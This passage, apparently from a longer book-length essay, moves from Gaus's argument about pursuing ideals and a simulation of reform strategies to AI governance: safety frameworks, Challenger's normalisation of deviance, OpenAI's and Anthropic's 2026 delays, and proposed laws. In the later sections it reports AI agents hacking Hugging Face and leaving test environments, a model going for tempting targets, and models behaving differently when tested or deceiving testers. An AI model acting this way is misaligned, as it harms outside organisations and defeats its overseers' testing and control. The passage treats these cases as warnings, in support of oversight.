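In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus treated the search for a just society as a problem of this kind on a much larger scale, and he restated the argument in a reply to critics (Gaus 2018). He pictured each possible set of institutions as a place on a map, with similar sets close together and more just sets on higher ground. Institutions affect one another, as the monopoly and the tax do, so the map has many peaks. If each institution contributed to justice independently of the others, there would be a single peak, and anyone who kept climbing would reach it.

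The number of possible societies is also enormous. Gaus borrowed an example from the social scientist Scott Page, in which a society makes decisions in ten areas of life and can use a market, officials or a vote in each. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible societies, and nobody has ever lived in most of them. Carroll uses another of Page's calculations to argue that a single peak is very unlikely. If 14 houses of different quality stand in a row, only about one in ten million of their possible orders has a single peak, meaning only one house that is better than its immediate neighbours. This calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats every order as equally likely, while similar institutions often work about equally well.

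Gaus illustrated the difficulty with someone whose ideal is a kind of market socialism. At present, officials decide what the public sector provides and markets do everything else, which this person scores at 50 out of 100. In the ideal, markets would still supply private goods, but citizens would vote on public services, incomes and jobs. Letting them vote on public services alone would be a step towards this, but the score might fall to 40 if rich people controlled the vote. Having officials set incomes might raise the score to 60, but this person thinks it would lead away from the ideal. Gaus called this "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him as saying that people have to choose between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and an ideal they are much less sure of.

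People are less sure about the ideal because all their evidence comes from societies that have existed. They can reasonably guess what one change to their own society would do, but not how four unfamiliar institutions would work together. Gaus expected people to change their minds about the ideal as they got closer to it and saw more of how it would work. The case for pursuing the ideal therefore depends most on the ideal's score, which is the score people know least about.

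### What crossing the valley costs

Five neighbouring arrangements in a row might be worth 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9 for every decade a society spends in them. A society that starts at 3 and accepts only improvements moves to 5 and stops there. To reach the 9, it would have to spend a decade at 4 and another at 2. Compared with staying at 5, it would lose 1 and then 3, then gain 4 in every later decade, for a net gain of 28 over a century.

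Now suppose the 9 was an error, and the last arrangement is really no better than the one before it, which is at 2. People find this out when they reach 2. If they can go back the way they came, they spend another decade at 4, and their losses total 5 by the time they return to the arrangement at 5. If they can't go back, they stay at 2 and lose 28 over the century.

The crossing is a good bet if the chance that the 9 is real is above about 15 per cent when they can return, or above 50 per cent when they can't. But this calculation adds up gains and losses across a whole century, and anyone who dies in the first two decades gets only the losses.

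Gaus would doubt that anyone could say whether the chance was nearer 15 or 50 per cent. He thought people have useful probabilities only for societies much like their own, and face uncertainty in Knight's sense beyond these. Still, the example shows that people don't need an exact figure if they can still turn back. A society might let one region try the crossing while the rest stay where they are. Gaus gives a similar example of a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make small improvements and a few work on something radically new.

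Gaus hoped disagreement would help, because people with other values and experience divide up the possibilities differently and may notice a route from 5 to 9 that doesn't pass through 2. But people who could learn the most from each other may be especially unwilling to listen. An evangelical Christian and a militant atheist, for example, may each think the other mad. Gaus suggested that ideas could still pass between them through a Catholic scientist who talks to the evangelical and a secular colleague who talks to both the Catholic and the atheist. He wanted an open society partly because it lets such chains form.

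David Wiens (2017), another political philosopher, distrusted the landscape metaphor, warning that people can overlook parts of a subject when they let a metaphor define it. Gaus replied that his landscape was a formal model, like game theory, and no longer depended on the comparison with mountains. A formal model can still leave things out. The heights in the example above stay the same for a century, whereas in a real society the height at 5 could fall in that time.

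### Simulating the two strategies

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) later used a landscape themselves to measure the drawbacks of each strategy. A computer generated thousands of terrains, each a grid of 33 by 33 possible societies, and placed two kinds of traveller at random points. Climbers moved to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stopped when none was better than their own. Ideal-seekers knew where the highest peak was and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to it, even if it was downhill. In a second experiment, the researchers removed between 3 and 39 per cent of the squares to represent societies that people could not bring about in practice.

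| | Climbers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal on complete terrain | 35% | 100% |
| Reached the ideal with squares missing | 31% | 67% |
| Average value where failed travellers stopped, as a share of the ideal | 56% | 37% |
| Ended below their starting point | 0% | 6% |

The last two rows are for terrain with missing squares. Ideal-seekers succeeded more often, but their failures were worse. Even on complete terrain, 17 per cent of their steps were downhill, and they spent 12 per cent of the journey below where they had started. If each step takes a generation, about one generation in eight would live in a worse society than the original one.

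The climbers' success rate may depend a good deal on how the computer built the terrain. Even when there was only one peak, 46 per cent of them stopped short of it, so something other than rival peaks must have stopped them. The simulation also gives the ideal-seekers an advantage, as Hankins and colleagues acknowledge, because they are given the exact location of the best society. Gaus's main objection was that nobody knows this location. The simulation shows how much a correct ideal might help, but a traveller heading for the wrong square would make many of the same sacrifices and might gain nothing.

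### Asking what people would want if they knew more

A society that chooses the wrong ideal can sometimes change it later, but people who gave a superintelligence the wrong goal might be unable to change it if the system was strong enough to stop them. Some thinkers have therefore proposed that people choose a method for finding the goal and leave the goal itself open.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He wanted an AI to work out what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act on those wishes where they agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood Fred would give him box B. Working out what Fred would want after years of learning and argument is much harder, and doing so for everyone is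 harder still. Because the result might be wrong, Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to block an action more easily than they could bring one about. He later wrote that nobody should try this with the first advanced AI they build.

People's wishes might not fit together even after perfect reflection. Suppose a third of people would rank three possible futures in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the AI first compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century, and it is one reason Sen did not expect pairwise comparisons to always identify a best society.

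Yudkowsky's proposal would have the AI hold back where wishes conflict. But holding back may also lead to a future that most people would have voted against. The programmers would have to decide in advance how much agreement is enough, and whether to count the wishes of children, animals or people not yet born.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes its time to work out what the best kind of future would be. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that people could act before they finished moral philosophy, as long as they were confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step. For example, they might go on curing diseases while putting off a decision about who may settle other stars.

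But someone would have to make everyone else wait. The long reflection would fail unless every country and company held off, perhaps for centuries, because a single group could launch settlers whom nobody could call back. The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a bad idea in 2021, partly because only a powerful world government could hold everyone back. Such a government might also come to control the debate, and its leaders would have a reason never to declare the debate finished.

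### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for the research organisation Forethought, defines this as a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education will help. Travellers lost in the wilderness can likewise climb to higher ground to look around before they decide where to go.

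MacAskill rejects utopian plans because every generation has been confident in its own and later generations have found them appalling. But he doesn't think Popper's piecemeal reform is enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when people will face many huge problems at once. They could solve the most urgent ones first and still not know whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. He suggests that they aim for things that would be useful in almost any good future, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe, while keeping many futures possible and improving how they debate and make decisions. He calls the list provisional. *Why Viatopia is Important* adds that people may support such a state when they would not support a full programme of reflection.

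MacAskill took the idea of generally useful goods from Rawls, whose list for individuals included income and freedom. Sen had objected that such a list leaves out what people can do with the goods, since a disabled person may be able to do much less with the same income than others can. The objection applies to societies too, since new wealth might help one country educate its citizens and help the rulers of another buy surveillance equipment.

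The items on MacAskill's list can also conflict. He wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but he also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn. The more firmly people protect those institutions, the harder it will be to replace them if they turn out to be bad. People can't decide how much of one aim to give up for the other without some idea of which futures are worth keeping open, and viatopia was supposed to let them postpone that question.

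### Choosing how to choose

All three proposals require people to choose a procedure now, using their current values. A procedure may allow later generations to change it, but only in the ways it permits. The men who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 let later Americans amend it if three-quarters of the states agreed. Today, thirteen states with less than 5 per cent of the population could block an amendment that everyone else wanted. The Constitution also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

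Sen's argument offers a partial answer, because people can compare procedures without knowing a perfect one. They can prefer those that leave more room for correction and give fewer people the power to block it. The American procedure had serious faults, but it allowed later generations to reject some of its framers' values. Americans used it to abolish slavery in 1865, though only after a civil war over slavery, and to give women the vote in 1920.

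## Do companies and governments act on what they learn?

Americans had the power to amend their Constitution for more than 70 years before they used that power to abolish slavery. People can know something is wrong, have a way to correct it, and still fail to do so for generations. Every plan that relies on feedback has this weakness. Bostrom's tests of a superintelligence, for example, help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

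### How NASA got used to a warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past two rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint was designed on the assumption that gas would never damage the rings, but engineers had found an eroded one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights.

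The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, decided that the joint had still worked, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared the next flight with that precedent instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. If managers raise the limit of acceptable damage by 20 per cent ten times, they end up accepting damage about six times as bad as at the start, though no single step looks reckless.

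On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled them. One engineer later complained that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. The people in the discussion looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, all four below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times.

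AI companies also tend to compare each model with the one before. A model that breaks its instructions in 3 per cent of tests looks good if its predecessor did so in 10 per cent, even if nobody would have accepted 3 per cent at the outset. AI models can also behave better when they are being tested, a problem NASA's engineers didn't have with rubber rings. And NASA was able to stop flying shuttles for 32 months after the accident, with no rival ready to take over its customers' trust and its lead in a few weeks. Even so, the lesson faded. Managers grew used to insulating foam hitting the shuttle, and in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

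### How biologists paused and then relaxed

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. Researchers held off, though no law required it. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where they estimated the danger to be greater. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for the research it funded.

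Scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. As such results came in and nobody fell ill, the NIH loosened its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale to diabetics in 1982.

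The biologists had several advantages over AI developers. Few laboratories could do the work, many depended on the same funder, and few people yet stood to make a fortune from it. The biologists could also test the feared outcome on mice. Their pause lasted only about seven months, so it is weak evidence that a competitive industry could sustain a long one.

They also started with strict rules and relaxed them when they had evidence of safety, so the strict rules stayed in force while the evidence was unclear. AI companies have mostly promised stricter safeguards once they have evidence of danger, so the weaker safeguards tend to stay in place when the evidence is unclear, unless a company treats doubt as a reason for caution.

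### Thresholds and promises to stop

The leading AI companies have written these promises into safety frameworks. A framework specifies in advance a dangerous ability, or "capability threshold", such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the frameworks it compared also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are not good enough. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

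Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not implement the safeguards in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

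Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. RAND had written that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

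Anthropic's old policy had some success. To comply with it, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar frameworks within months. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish non-binding safety goals and grade its progress towards them. Anthropic must also report on risk every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts review the reports. Outsiders can make good use of these reports, as METR did when it criticised the one on the July models.

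In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic's worry about stopping alone is reasonable, because a less careful company might take the lead. But a promise to stop matters most when adequate safeguards are out of reach, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it began to expect that situation. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

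OpenAI's framework tracks AI models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and self-improvement. In April 2025 the company loosened it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said it would first check that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

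A clause like this can spread one company's mistake to others. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them releases such a model, which gives the others a reason to relax too. Google DeepMind also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That September it made the framework stricter in other ways, adding a threshold for AI that can manipulate people on a large scale, beginning to address models that might resist being changed or shut down, and extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of AI.

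### The delays of 2026

According to Fortune (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 7 August it announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached its framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so it slowed Astra's development and release.

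OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts found Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. On 1 September, the company therefore confirmed the "critical" rating, its first for any model. To see whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, OpenAI set it very hard problems and left tempting targets nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for these targets in 56 per cent of tests when the usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra with extra monitoring, but at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

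The framework worked here much as its designers intended, because a test result led to a delay and stronger safeguards. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to resume. It also used the July attack as the basis for its test with tempting targets, so a perfect score is better evidence against a repeat of that attack than against some new kind of misbehaviour. Later in September, the company also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

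OpenAI then tightened its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it. Such a "safety case" is a structured argument supported by evidence, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone from another team would write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the argument, and that each senior leader reviewing it could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. These rules address two of the failures before Challenger, because the team that wants to go ahead has to make the case for safety and cannot simply overrule a leader who objects. However, everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI. That summer, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible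 for assessing catastrophic risks, but the company said the team remained, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Anthropic was slower to hold back, concluding in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report also described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it never meant to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

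On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped after the announcement. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task that leading models can complete grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks, so a short delay gives rivals a limited advantage. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a year's delay would be far harder for one company to accept.

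Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that people who want to stay in charge of their civilisation will need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

### Staff who doubt their own models

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

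OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The report does not establish how dangerous the models are, because its sources were anonymous and nobody outside the companies can examine the models, but it does show that the worry is common among people who can see the evidence. At least one of them had already acted on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

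Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for use inside the companies. This would prevent criminals from using them but do little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Restricting models to internal use would also give the public and independent researchers less chance to find faults, and leave more of the decisions to a few executives.

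### Whether anyone will recognise a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to waste most of the warnings they get. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, contrasts AI companies with NASA in the 1960s. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon did so. But when an AI does something unexpected, its developers can't trace the fault and instead retrain the AI until the behaviour is rare.

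They also expect the warnings to be ambiguous. An AI may try to escape only occasionally and only in an artificial test, so people can say that it was playing a role. When a later AI tries a little harder, escape attempts will no longer be news. The damage may also not grow steadily with capability. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. An AI that could defeat humanity would not try and fail, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a disease, companies might argue that they had to build stronger AI quickly to defend against the next one.

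Yudkowsky and Soares think even a major shock might not help. Scientists could not rule out that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory accident, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people tend to respond to a shock with whatever plan is ready, so those who want a halt should prepare for one now.

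They wrote in August 2025 that the world had answered the existing warnings with a "collective shrug". That is no longer accurate, since a year later OpenAI stopped some of its training and both companies paused some of their tests. OpenAI's new guidelines also call for an investigation like NASA's of Apollo 1 after a serious incident. Researchers would repeat parts of the training with suspected causes removed, to find out which one mattered. This could identify a bad training task, though it might not explain what the model had learned from it.

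But the attack on Hugging Face was unusually hard to dismiss, because a victim outside the company could confirm it. If a model successfully deceived its testers, nobody would know there was a warning to discuss. The Challenger disaster also suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares put too much emphasis on technical understanding. Engineers knew far more about the booster joint than anyone knows about the inside of a large AI model. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer even warned about the joint failure that destroyed the shuttle, but managers there and at NASA let the launch go ahead.

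### Laws that wait for evidence

The International AI Safety Report says governments face an *evidence dilemma* because AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its dangers appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected when harm comes. The 2026 edition adds that models have become more likely to behave differently when tested, which makes good evidence harder to get.

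In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei favoured starting with transparency. Companies would have to publish information about their models' risks, which lawmakers would later use to write binding rules. Like Popper's piecemeal reformer, he wanted to learn from a modest step before taking a bigger one. He worried that detailed rules written too soon would amount to "safety theater", measures that look protective but achieve little.

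California's September 2025 law, SB 53, is one of his models. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would have allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause, but would have required the company to explain why.

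Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that this approach was too slow on Amodei's own forecast. He noted that Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, while California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light law. If Congress had started on a binding law in January 2026 and taken as long as California, it would have finished in November 2028, about ten months after the later of Amodei's dates. Waiting for transparency reports first would have delayed the law further.

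Legislators can be much quicker in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, partly because officials had already drafted or proposed many of the measures. Critics have argued ever since that the act gave the government too much power. Lawmakers could avoid writing AI rules in a panic by passing binding ones now that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Anthropic set a goal of proposing such a "regulatory ladder", with policies that become stricter as risks increase. But officials would face the same ambiguity that Anthropic had found in its own thresholds, and companies would have a strong interest in arguing that their models fell just short. To reduce this problem, a law could follow the example of the biologists' rules and apply the stricter rule until a company shows that its model is below the threshold.

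Amodei has since asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He proposes principles for legislation, and Johnson reports that he urged the federal government to adopt pauses in training. Hashim's criticism therefore applies much less to Amodei's present position than to his January one, but it still applies to gradual regulation in general. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for instance, asks governments to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". The success of this approach depends on whether governments can revise the rules as fast as the models change.

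The European Union is the first large test of whether governments act on what they learn. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By that date, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers. The Commission had reportedly questioned both companies by mid-October, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. That is fast for a regulator, but at METR's rate, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete multiplies by about two and a half in five months. According to The Next Web,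 some lawyers also argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, which would mean the law does not apply to the stage of development at which the agents did their damage.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would restrict AI without waiting for more evidence. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. Unclear evidence would count as a reason to stop. This risks banning too much, and a critical article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize some of today's AI.

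In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It would target the process that could leave governments the least time to respond, without affecting a hospital that uses AI to read scans. But legislators would have to decide how much AI may contribute to building better AI. METR's estimates suggest that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research considerably, so a strict limit would force the company to change how it works now, while a loose one might never take effect.
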